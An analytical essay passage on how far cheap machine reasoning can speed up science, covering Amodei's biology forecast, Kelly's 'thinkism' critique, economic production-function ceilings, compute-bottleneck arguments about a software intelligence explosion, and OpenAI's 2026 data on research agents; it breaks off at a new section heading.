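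Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, as one hypothesis among others, by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that each new bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But twenty useful bits are enough to pick out one possibility among a million, and a few pictures contain millions of bits.

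titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, replied that those bits are mostly the wrong ones. Under Newton's law all masses attract one another, but two falling apples in a video move down side by side without approaching each other. Taken at face value, that counts against the law. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart do attract each other, but in ten seconds the pull would move each of them only about a billionth of a metre, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller, which doesn't affect the argument.) To explain the fall by gravity, the observer would also have to imagine an enormous mass somewhere below the picture. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground exerts a constant force on everything, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

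More frames would barely help, because once twenty frames have shown an apple speeding up at a steady rate, the next two thousand mostly repeat the same information. In 1798 Henry Cavendish did detect the gravitational attraction between objects in a room, but he used lead balls weighing about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

Yudkowsky and titotal are partly talking past each other. Yudkowsky claims only that the machine would think of general relativity, while titotal asks whether it would have good reason to believe it. For discovery, belief matters more, and Bayes' rule shows when evidence can supply it. For two theories A and B,

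odds of A against B after the data = odds before × (probability of the data under A) / (probability of the data under B)

If both theories predict the same data, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change, however clever the observer. By the third frame of an ordinary video, a falling apple has dropped about two centimetres. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity corrects Newton's law by around one part in a billion, so the predicted positions differ by less than the width of an atom. The frames can't distinguish the two theories, and anyone who prefers simple theories will choose the simpler one.

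Still, an apple could suggest the right idea. Einstein began to develop general relativity in 1907 from the thought that a person in a small closed room can't tell gravity from acceleration. The spaceship that titotal lists as a rival explanation is an example of this. A brilliant observer might reach that idea from the webcam alone.

The study of Mercury's orbit was held back first by a lack of data and then by a lack of ideas. The orbit slowly rotates, and in 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated that it was rotating faster than Newton's law allowed, by about 38 arcseconds (a hundredth of a degree) a century. He could detect such a small difference only because astronomers had been timing Mercury precisely for generations. Without those measurements, even a genius could not have known that Newton's law was wrong. After 1859 the evidence was in print, but nobody explained it until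 Einstein did in 1915. He also drew on later research into light, so better thinking alone could not have eliminated the 56-year delay, but it probably could have shortened it.

The story fits this division. Its characters outwit the aliens partly by reading the aliens' physics papers and learning far more from them than the aliens had, but they still depend on experiments that somebody had carried out. For real science, it would be useful to know how many observations in the archives are still unexplained, as Mercury's orbit once was, but nobody has a good estimate.

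### Better tools and better choices

Amodei claims a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most of them are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times faster. If he is right, thinking power also helps determine what scientists can physically measure and change.

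Expansion microscopy, a technique he mentions, shows how this can work. Ordinary light microscopes blur together details less than about 250 nanometres apart, and engineers had spent decades building elaborate microscopes to get around this. In 2015 Fei Chen, Paul Tillberg and Edward Boyden at MIT enlarged the specimen instead. They filled brain tissue with a polymer like the one in disposable nappies and added water, which made the tissue swell to about 4.5 times its size in every direction. A conventional microscope could then distinguish details about 70 nanometres apart.

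A better thinker can also get by with fewer experiments, as the AI model in Jaffe and Sherburn's test did. Both kinds of saving are largest when scientists can quickly try something else, and smaller in fields that depend on one huge instrument, such as a gravitational-wave detector.

### Researchers that can be copied

Until recently the supply of scientists could grow only slowly, because each one takes decades to train. In October 2026 Smith argued that AI removes this limit, because a company that wants more researchers can build more data centres. AI researchers start out knowing the literature, which relieves the burden of knowledge, and they can look for links between distant fields, as Swanson did by hand. Smith expects a cycle in which discoveries raise incomes and people spend part of the extra income on more machines.

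Smith assumes only that a thousand agents can work on many problems at once, not that they can solve one problem a thousand times faster. He concedes that AI has improved more slowly at open-ended conceptual work, which may need people for some time, though he would bet against this lasting.

A million copies may not produce a million different ideas, however. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes an experiment in which 12 leading models from four companies proposed hypotheses with similar meanings in two natural sciences. People also copy one another, but the result suggests that the supply of distinct ideas will grow more slowly than the number of agents.

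Extra intelligence may stop helping at some point. In another 2026 essay on Noahpinion, Smith discusses the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, which gains little once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly think trained people are already close to the limit at tasks such as forecasting elections, because much of the outcome is random. Clifford Sosin, another writer Smith quotes, says a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between facts better but "doesn't produce new facts".

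Smith argues that machines could transform science without being much cleverer than the best people, because they can be copied and can handle far more data at once. He suggests that some parts of nature follow "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for a person to understand but that a machine could learn and use. His example is language, which programs now write fluently although linguists never reduced it to a few simple rules. Plasmas and economies might be similar. This is speculation, and programs could learn language from trillions of words that people had already written, an advantage they lack with plasmas.

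### Amodei's forecast for biology

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is the most detailed attempt to combine these arguments with their limits. He assumes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at once, each 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He argues that such a system would neither transform the world within days nor add very little, and he names five things that would hold it back.

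| What limits intelligence | Amodei's example | What might ease it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a fixed time | Tests on cells in place of live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have too few results | Building a bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems, or the chemistry of the body | Tools that isolate one effect, though chaos remains |
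| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, people's habits | Better trial systems, or places with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | The speed of light | Nothing |

Over time, he thinks, intelligence "increasingly routes around" these limits, although they never vanish completely.

He forecasts that once an AI as capable as the one he describes arrives, it could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. This tenfold speed-up follows from his belief that the key tools would arrive ten times faster. He is very sceptical of a hundredfold speed-up, because some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones, and experiments have to be repeated and improved a certain number of times.

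The forecast also depends on Amodei's claim that the key discoveries drive more than half of progress and that everything else mostly follows from them. If they drove exactly half and sped up tenfold while the other half continued at its old pace, biology would advance 5.5 times faster, and a century of progress would take about 18 years. To get close to ten years, the routine work of confirming and applying discoveries would have to speed up almost as much as the discoveries.

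### What Amodei has said since

Amodei has kept the forecast but has said more about what might delay it. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Believes A.I. Could Double Human Lifespans* (Observer, 2025) reports his suggestion at Davos that AI could bring a century of biological progress, perhaps including a doubled human lifespan, as early as 2030. He added that the physical world and "limits on human institutions" would do the most to slow this progress. In January 2026 he repeated his definition of powerful AI word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

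A month later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that such an AI didn't exist yet, and that its arrival would be only "the starting gun". After that, people would still have to make discoveries, manufacture drugs and get them approved and delivered. He pointed out that the world has had a polio vaccine for decades and still hasn't eradicated the disease. He also worried that the number of new drug candidates would overwhelm regulators. The essay had already listed institutions among the limits, but by 2026 he gave them more weight.

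In July 2026, Dario Amodei told the medical news outlet STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of progress a year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. He blamed the limits of current AI, scientists' inexperience with it and the infrastructure around research. But in August he repeated his forecast of tenfold faster progress, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*.

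In November he made a bolder claim in a video for investors before Anthropic's stock market listing, saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in less than a decade". The essay had predicted only the end of most cancer, with some rare types persisting, and warned that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. The dates roughly agree if powerful AI arrives by about 2027, because five to ten years later is 2032 to 2037. But the video, which was part of a sales pitch, left out that condition.

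Kalinic, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*, collects the drug industry's replies to Amodei's forecast. Dave Ricks, who runs Eli Lilly, thought it unlikely because most of biology is still unmapped and randomised trials in people take a long time. Jeff Leiden of Vertex Pharmaceuticals said his company had tried about 50 AI companies on some 10,000 compounds, and none had produced a working drug on its own. This is good evidence about the AI of the past few years, but it doesn't test Amodei's forecast, which is about a system he said in February didn't exist.

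### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, had made the general objection in 2008 on his blog, The Technium. In *Thinkism* he imagines that an AI smarter than any human appears in 2045, and says that "not much" would happen the next day. Thinkism is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that nobody can learn how cells age just by reading and thinking about everything biologists have written, because the necessary experiments haven't been done. Those experiments take days, months or years, since living things have their own pace. He adds that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

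Kelly's claim about the collider is too strong, since Le Verrier's anomaly went unexplained for decades and there may be other unexplained results now. But Kelly is mainly arguing against the idea of an overnight transformation, which Amodei also rejects. Kelly agrees that a very intelligent AI would speed up science. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a shorter version, he adds that persistence and imagination often matter more than IQ, but a tireless AI that can try many approaches might have plenty of both. Kelly's disagreement with Amodei is over how many rounds of experiment a discovery takes and how long each round has to last.

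Suppose a biologist wants a treatment that slows ageing in mice. She tests ten treatments, studies the best one, designs ten variations on it, and repeats this for ten rounds. A mouse lives about two and a half years, so the project takes 25 years, even if she thinks instantly. There are three ways to shorten it.

| Change | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Ten rounds, each lasting a mouse's lifetime | 25 years |
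| Better choices, so that four rounds are enough | 10 years |
| A blood test that predicts lifespan after three months | 2.5 years |
| Every possible sequence of choices tested at once | 2.5 years, but with 10 billion groups of mice |

Better thinking helps directly with the choices and perhaps with inventing the blood test. Testing many mice in parallel makes each round more informative, but using it to replace the rounds would be absurdly expensive.

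### Where the shortcuts run out

*Think Twice*, a direct reply to Kelly, suggests several of these shortcuts. They include running experiments in parallel, as drug companies do when robots test thousands of compounds at once, and building chemical networks that imitate a cell but react faster. The paper also cites the Second World War as proof that research can speed up sharply. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because radar and the jet engine were both in development before the war, and governments supplied enormous amounts of money as well as talent.

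Biologists already use fast-responding systems. In 1993 Cynthia Kenyon's laboratory found that changing one gene roughly doubled the lifespan of a small worm that normally lives for two to three weeks. A test that would take more than a century in people took a couple of months. But changes to related genes in mice have lengthened life by much less, and nobody has shown that they would work in people. Scientists still have to find out whether results from a fast system hold in a slower one.

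Simulation has the same weakness, as Kelly noticed. A program can run a model cell a thousand times faster than a real one, but before biologists can trust the model, they have to compare it with real cells at their normal speed. They can do some of that checking with old data. For example, they can test whether a marker of ageing in decades-old blood samples predicts when the donors died. But they can't learn from those samples whether a new drug that improves the marker also delays death, because none of the donors took the drug.

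The reply to Kelly fails most clearly for clinical trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so the effect is hard to detect. He is right that powerful drugs need smaller trials, and as a rule of thumb, a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that he confuses the chance that a trial succeeds with the time it takes. Osteoporosis, which weakens the bones, shows the difference. Researchers have an unusually good test for it in rats, and about 84 per cent of its phase III trials succeed, compared with 58 per cent for all diseases, yet only two drugs for it are in late-stage development.

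Fractures are fairly rare and unpredictable, so to show that a drug prevents them, a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Enrolling more people could shorten the trial, but it would cost more, and a drug that strengthens bone slowly might not have time to work. Measuring bone density instead would be much quicker. According to Teslo, it took 12 years to get this measure qualified for osteoporosis trials, mostly because companies held the data separately and the approval process was slow and unclear. Teslo also expects AI to design better drugs only after it has learned from many more early trials in people, so slow trials limit the thinking as well.

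### Finding the problem

In *Artificial intelligence for science*, Battleday and Gershman (2024) divide the thinking that science requires into two problems. In what they call the easy problem, a scientist has already decided what to predict, which data to use and how to score the answer, though finding the answer may still be extremely difficult. The hard problem is to make these decisions in the first place, by choosing which phenomena a theory should explain and what conditions it has to meet.

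Their best example is oxygen. In 1986 a program called STAHLp "discovered" it by repairing a contradiction between two beliefs. One was that mercury is made of its calx, a red powder, plus phlogiston, a substance chemists thought burning things released. The other was that the calx is made of mercury plus a gas. But the programmers had already taken Antoine Lavoisier's great step when they wrote down those beliefs. In the 1770s most chemists in continental Europe didn't think air took part in chemical reactions, so they rarely measured it. Lavoisier included air and insisted that the weights before and after a reaction balance.

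The same is true of AI Feynman, a program that can recover Newton's law of gravity from a table of masses, positions and forces. Whoever made the table had already decided that mass and position were the quantities that mattered, which the webcam observer would have to work out. With AlphaFold, DeepMind's researchers made the crucial choice when they stopped trying to predict how a protein folds and predicted only its final shape. That let them use evolutionary data that reveal little about the folding process.

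If finding problems is the scarce kind of thinking, a million machines that can only solve them will help much less than Smith expects. Battleday and Gershman thought in 2024 that only people could find problems, and *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* makes a similar argument two years later. AI systems improved enormously between the two papers, and the model that Jaffe and Sherburn tested was good at choosing its next experiment. But people wrote the eight problems and decided how to score them, so the test is weak evidence of whether a machine would have found those problems worth asking about.

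The two kinds of thinking overlap. Battleday and Gershman say that ordinary graduate students reformulate problems all the time, and learn which problems matter from supervisors and colleagues. A machine might learn this judgement too, since much of it is visible in papers, reviews and grant decisions. The history of CRISPR suggests how useful that could be. After Charpentier and Doudna's teams presented a bacterial enzyme as a programmable tool in 2012, several laboratories used it to edit human cells within about half a year. Some of these laboratories had started before the paper came out, though none as early as the 1990s.

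## What do economic models say happens when thinking becomes cheap?

Kelly and Amodei agree that extra intelligence would speed up science and that experiments would limit the speedup, but we can't work out from general arguments how large it would be. Economists have a formula for questions like this, which they usually use to work out how a factory's output changes when the firm hires more workers without buying more machines. Some now apply it to research, with thinking in place of workers.

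### A formula with a ceiling

Suppose that research in some field needs only thinking, L, and computation, K, and count today's supply of each as 1. The constant-elasticity production function gives the rate of progress, Y, as

Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much computation matters at the starting point, and ρ (rho) sets how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, so a lab that runs out of computers can make up for it by thinking more. In the limit as ρ approaches 0, every doubling of thinking multiplies progress by the same factor, so progress can grow without end. When ρ is below 0, the inputs are complements. Extra thinking helps less and less, and progress can't pass a ceiling unless computation grows too. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution instead, which is 1/(1 − ρ), so a ρ below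 0 means an elasticity below 1.

The ceiling is the value Y approaches when K stays at 1 and L grows without limit. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero (a thousand to the power −1 is a thousandth), so the thinking term disappears and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights, α is one half, so at ρ = −1 the ceiling is 2, and unlimited thinking would only double the rate of progress.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Progress with 10 times more thinking | Progress with 1,000 times more thinking | Ceiling |
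|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |

At ρ = −1, the formula with equal weights is Amdahl's law for a job that is half thinking. The last two rows of the table show why economists find it hard to estimate the ceiling. Ten times more thinking speeds up progress 2.8 times in the first of these rows and 3.2 times in the second, a difference that could easily be lost in messy data. Yet however much thinking is added, the speedup can't exceed 32 times in the first row, while it has no limit in the second.

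### Research as many tasks

The 2025 model by Jones replaces the two inputs with many research tasks, such as choosing a question, running an instrument and analysing the results. People can do any of the tasks, and machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, can do a share of them. The model also includes a measure of how well machines do their tasks and a parameter θ (theta), which plays the same role as ρ and sets how strongly a poorly performed task holds back the rest. The research team spends a fixed budget in whatever way brings the fastest progress.

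Jones shows that the return to slightly better machines equals the machines' share of research spending, because a machine that does 1 per cent more for the same money is like a 1 per cent discount on that part of the bill. In the United States and other rich countries, about two thirds of research spending goes on people. Making machines 1 per cent better would therefore speed up progress by at most about a third of 1 per cent, and probably less, because the remaining third also includes buildings and materials. When θ is negative, the return also falls as machines improve, since the team spends a growing share of its money on the tasks that machines can't do.

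For a very large improvement, Jones derives a ceiling. If s is the machines' initial share of spending, then infinitely good machines multiply the rate of progress by

(1 − s)^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

At θ = −1, b is one half and the exponent is −2. If machines do half the tasks and account for half the spending, the gain is (1/2)^(−2), or fourfold.

This is twice the ceiling in the two-input formula for the same strength of bottleneck, because Jones's team can move its money between tasks. Suppose the budget originally pays for one unit of work on every task. When the machines become infinitely good, their half of the tasks costs nothing, so the team spends everything on the other half and buys two units of work on each of those tasks. At θ = −1 the rate of progress is the harmonic mean of the work done on all tasks, and the harmonic mean of 2 and infinity is 4. The gain would be only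 twofold if money couldn't buy any more of the other half, for example because it consisted of waiting for a slot on a telescope.

The example also assumes that machines start out barely cheaper than people. If they are already much cheaper, they do half the tasks for less than half the spending, so improving them helps less. In Jones's main case, machines account for a third of the spending, and making them infinitely good multiplies the rate of progress by 2.25. If AI does only half of the machines' work, and instruments that don't improve do the rest, the rate is multiplied by 1.44.

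A gain of 1.44 times would still matter a great deal over time. If it applied to economic growth, it would raise a rate of 1.8 per cent a year to about 2.6 per cent. After 150 years people would be about 50 times as rich as today instead of about 15 times.

The ceiling rises much faster when machines take over more kinds of work. The table uses Jones's equation with θ = −1 and an initial machine share of a third, and assumes machines are infinitely productive at every task they do.

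| Share of people's current research tasks that machines take over | Largest possible gain in the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Jones asks what it would take for progress to become ten times faster, the speedup Amodei forecasts for biology. With these numbers, that is impossible until machines take over slightly more than half of what researchers now do. At 60 per cent, the machines would need to be around a hundred times better than today's, and at 80 per cent only about ten times better. So in this model, a machine that is fairly good at most research tasks is more useful than one that is brilliant at a few.

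These results depend on θ being around −1. Jones's main evidence is a 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ for hundreds of fields of science and technology. The estimates were all negative, with a median of about −1. But the study compared teams of different people, so it measures how far a strong colleague can make up for a weak one. θ could be higher or lower when a machine's reasoning has to make up for a missing experiment.

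Jones also makes a more intuitive argument. A computer can do the calculations for a large regression, the economist's standard statistical tool, in a minute. They would take a person a lifetime by hand, yet economists don't understand the economy millions of times better. This is a convincing argument that some other part of economics is a bottleneck, but it doesn't establish how much of that part a machine could do now.

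### Do the returns to intelligence saturate?

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply the same kind of formula to the whole economy. They divide it into an intelligence sector, which includes everything people could do remotely, and a physical sector. Surgery counts as physical, despite the thought it takes, because the surgeon has to be there. In their main scenario, intelligence and physical work are complements, so adding more AI to a fixed amount of physical production brings smaller and smaller gains, which they call intelligence saturation.

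They cite several pieces of evidence for this. People with very high IQs aren't proportionately more successful, and among the highest earners, those who earn more score slightly lower on tests of cognitive ability. Computers became vastly cheaper over several decades but added only moderately to economic growth. They also cite Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity has fallen.

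This evidence is fairly weak for research because income is a poor measure of discovery and the fall in research productivity has several other possible explanations. Kording and Marinescu also use an elasticity of about 0.7, which measures how easily American manufacturers swap workers for machines, to represent how easily intelligence replaces physical work. They acknowledge that if the intelligence and physical sectors were substitutes, growth in AI could raise output without limit, so their paper mostly explains which assumptions saturation requires.

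### Measuring both inputs in AI research

AI research is a better place to estimate the formula, because nearly all its experiments run on computers and economists can count both the researchers and the computing. The estimate also matters for forecasts of AI itself. Some people expect a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve the algorithms behind AI and the improved systems do the same faster, so progress keeps accelerating without new hardware. If thinking and computation are strong complements, a shortage of computing would probably stop this process early.

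In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study how the companies responded to prices. They didn't measure discoveries. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over the period, and a company that can easily substitute computing for researchers should respond by buying far more computing per researcher.

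At these companies, computing per employee rose by about 2.6 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in pay relative to the price of computing. This elasticity of 2.58 is well above 1, so thinking and computation look like substitutes and there is no ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu then tested a different assumption, that researchers need experiments on nearly the scale of the largest current models, rather than just computing. When a company's largest model takes a hundred times more computing than the one before, an experiment at a hundredth of its size also takes a hundred times more. Measured this way, the price of an experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, even though each FLOP got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as buyers do when something has no substitute. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a value below zero,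 but the estimate isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking is useless without more experiments.

So the same data give opposite answers, depending on whether the scarce input is computation or large experiments. Neither estimate is very solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training its main models. This makes the number of large experiments the same for every company and year, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. When they calculated the price of computing another way, the first estimate's elasticity came out at 0.89, which is on the complements side of 1 but too close to 1 to be conclusive.

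Whitfill and Wu also conclude that if the inputs are substitutes, an intelligence explosion is possible as long as better algorithms add machine researchers faster than new ideas get harder to find. If the inputs are complements, an explosion could happen only if each improvement made the next one proportionally easier. If that were true, human researchers would be enough to set it off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

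### Davidson's case against a computing bottleneck

Epoch AI had made the opposing argument with the same manufacturing estimate that Kording and Marinescu use. That estimate, an elasticity of 0.7, corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which with equal weights gives a ceiling of a little under 6. Tom Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He accepts that published estimates of ρ, from about −1.2 to −0.15, imply a cap on AI software progress of between 2 and 100 times today's pace, but he thinks they are a poor guide to AI research.

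One of Davidson's reasons is that the estimates typically cover cases in which the ratio of workers to machines varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would multiply the amount of thinking by thousands or more. They also consider only extra workers of the same quality, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee.

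Another reason is that people find new ways of working when one input becomes abundant. A factory that doubles its workforce may have nothing for the extra workers to do in the first year, but over decades its owners can redesign it. Estimates of ρ that cover longer periods tend to be closer to zero. Davidson thinks AI researchers who work very fast might redesign their own methods in days or weeks.

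The most important reason is specific to AI. Researchers need computation to run experiments, and if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same machines can run twice as many experiments. The supposedly fixed input therefore grows as research succeeds.

This works only if small experiments are informative enough. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms make the largest models more efficient too, so the number of experiments companies can run at nearly that scale stays the same. Davidson answers that companies' largest models have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing, so the number of such experiments must have fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms kept improving. His reply is good if his guess about the numbers is right, but progress might still have been faster with more large experiments.

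Davidson also estimates ρ from the maximum speed-up it implies. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up AI software progress less than tenfold, given how much computation they could save by designing better experiments and stopping bad ones early, so he infers that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. But this relies on an intuition about the speed-up, which the formula is meant to predict, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum. He concludes that a lack of computing probably wouldn't matter early in an intelligence explosion but could well matter later. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, in under a year, better software alone could produce gains equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training computation.

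### Where the starting point comes from

The ceiling has another weakness, which is that it is always relative to today. Take ρ = −1 with equal weights, and imagine a company with today's computers but a tenth of the thinking. The formula puts its speed at 1/(0.5 + 5), or 0.18 of today's speed. If an economist there used the same formula with equal weights, but took her own company as the starting point, she would conclude that unlimited thinking could only double its speed, to 0.36 of today's. Her ceiling is wrong, because today's companies already go faster than that, and the formula gives us no more reason to choose equal weights than it gives her.

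The formula is symmetrical, so a low ρ also limits what extra computing can do. Computing for AI experiments has grown far more than the number of researchers since the early 2010s. If the two were strong complements, extra computing should be nearly worthless by now and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on it, but they aren't. Defenders of the low ceiling can reply that the number of large experiments hasn't grown in the same way, so experiments could still be scarce. The objection is therefore stronger against the simple version of the formula than against the version with large experiments.

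The weights should reflect how much each input is worth now. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) provides a rough estimate, based on asking the company's researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 per cent of their team's computing or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. If those losses are about equally bad, the weight on computing is about 0.6. Agents also do some of the thinking, so losing 40 per cent of the people means losing less than 40 per cent of the thinking, which brings the weights closer to equal. This supports Davidson's choice of equal weights, at least for one company in late 2026. However, the ceilings are very sensitive to the weights. At ρ = −0.2, raising the weight on computing from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the ceiling from 32 to about 13.

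A safety measure provided further evidence that computing is scarce. In August, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run its Astra model, and the computing they used for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in a week. OpenAI's earlier report, also called *Research acceleration* (September 2026), shows that experiments on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing in the same week, so researchers evidently already had other uses for it.

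### What happened when thinking got cheaper at OpenAI

The amount of thinking available to OpenAI's researchers has increased suddenly, so their experience is a partial test of these models. By October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), each researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May.

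The agents' estimated success rate without help also rose between March and October, from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that some of the rise may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives some of the results by type of work.

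| Type of work | Success rate without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Starting a training run | 35% |
| Writing the code that serves models to users | 25% |

Jones's model is about this kind of unevenness. If the tasks are complements, the success rates at the bottom of the table matter more than those at the top. In September OpenAI predicted the same for its own work. It expected the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks, and thought computing might matter more as other bottlenecks shrank.

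OpenAI's 46 per cent is the success rate on tasks that researchers handed to agents, so it isn't the share of all research tasks that machines have taken over from people. If it were, Jones's equation would give a ceiling of nearly eightfold, with θ = −1 and machines taking a third of spending. People also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the six months to July.

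The tasks that researchers don't hand over to AI may be the ones that matter most. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and the researchers who worked on its initial training credited people with every central idea. Two months later, some researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Those who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One researcher told OpenAI they had no confidence that people would keep this lead for long.

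If the extra thinking had greatly sped up progress, the models should eventually improve faster. OpenAI's index of model capability has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, and a similar index from Epoch AI has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The indexes combine different tests, so the gap between them means little. Neither rate is close to a multiple of the earlier pace, though most of the growth in agent use came too late in 2026 to have affected the models much. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of computing had also grown, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the agents.

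Tests with clear scores may also overstate what cheap thinking adds. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that agents handle much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark-based forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. The length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted.

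### Saving computation by choosing better experiments

The TasteVal study by Jaffe and Sherburn, in which AI models and people chose experiments with equal computing, comes closer to testing Davidson's main claim. In the formula, getting the same result from half the computation counts as doubling K. If the best model's 2.3-fold saving held for a whole field, it would raise the ceiling 2.3 times for any ρ below zero.

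The models' efficiency also doubled about every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and has doubled about every 3 months since then. A run by the best model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for one by a human expert.

Jaffe and Sherburn directly tested whether more thinking saves computation. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran instead of waiting. It began writing down numerical predictions before seeing the results and setting rules for when to abandon an experiment. It then used computation 1.38 times as efficiently, but the total cost rose by 53 per cent. The uncertainty range for the efficiency figure is 0.86 to 2.18, so the true gain could be zero.

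The models' final results improved much more slowly than their efficiency in reaching a given level. The best score a model reached with its full 40 hours of computing, measured relative to the experts, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. We would expect roughly this pattern if thinking could replace much of the computation but not all of it, although scores on different problems are hard to compare on one scale.

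Two other results limit how far we can generalise. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, which is usually unknown in real research, and the models' efficiency roughly halved. With so few problems, this could be chance. They also looked for components that nobody had published before and found none in 540 submissions from the models. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the problems probably didn't call for inventions.

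The study is good evidence that thinking can replace computation in experiments small enough to run on a single graphics processor, but Davidson's disagreement with Whitfill and Wu is largely about whether small experiments are enough.

### Physics and biology

Economists haven't settled the size of the ceiling even for AI research, where they can count both inputs, and they are much further from settling it for other sciences. An hour on a telescope and a year of watching patients have no common unit. Progress is also harder to measure, because biologists can't score a result on a test set minutes after an experiment.

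Davidson's strongest argument doesn't carry over to other sciences either. Better AI software lets the next AI experiment use less computing, but a better theory of ageing doesn't make mice age faster. His argument that people find new methods over time does apply to any science, and expansion microscopy is a good example of such a method. But the formula takes the current methods as given. Someone who had fitted it to protein structure in 2017 would have found that extra computing and extra researchers both brought little, and would have had no reason to expect AlphaFold.

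Money may also be a poor substitute for the missing input in these fields. The fourfold gain in Jones's model depends on spending the savings from machines on whatever is still scarce. A drug company can recruit patients at more hospitals, but it can't shorten an eighteen-month treatment to six months by spending more. Savings that cover half the cost of a collider don't give physicists a working one. In such fields the ceiling is closer to that of the two-input formula, unless better thinking removes the need for some of the waiting.

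Jones points out that medicine may face a second limit. People live longer only if doctors get better at treating many diseases, since somebody who survives cancer can still die of heart disease. Even if AI made cancer research ten times faster, life expectancy would rise much less unless research on other causes of death also sped up. Similarly, industries with slow progress hold back overall progress in the economy.

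Jones suggests estimating θ field by field. Researchers would list the tasks that lead to some result, measure how well people and machines do each one, vary the effort spent on particular tasks, and see how much the result changes. This is feasible in software, where such an experiment takes days. For a new drug, the result that matters is an approved medicine, so the first answers would take about thirteen years at the current pace.

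## Where has cheap machine reasoning sped up research so far?

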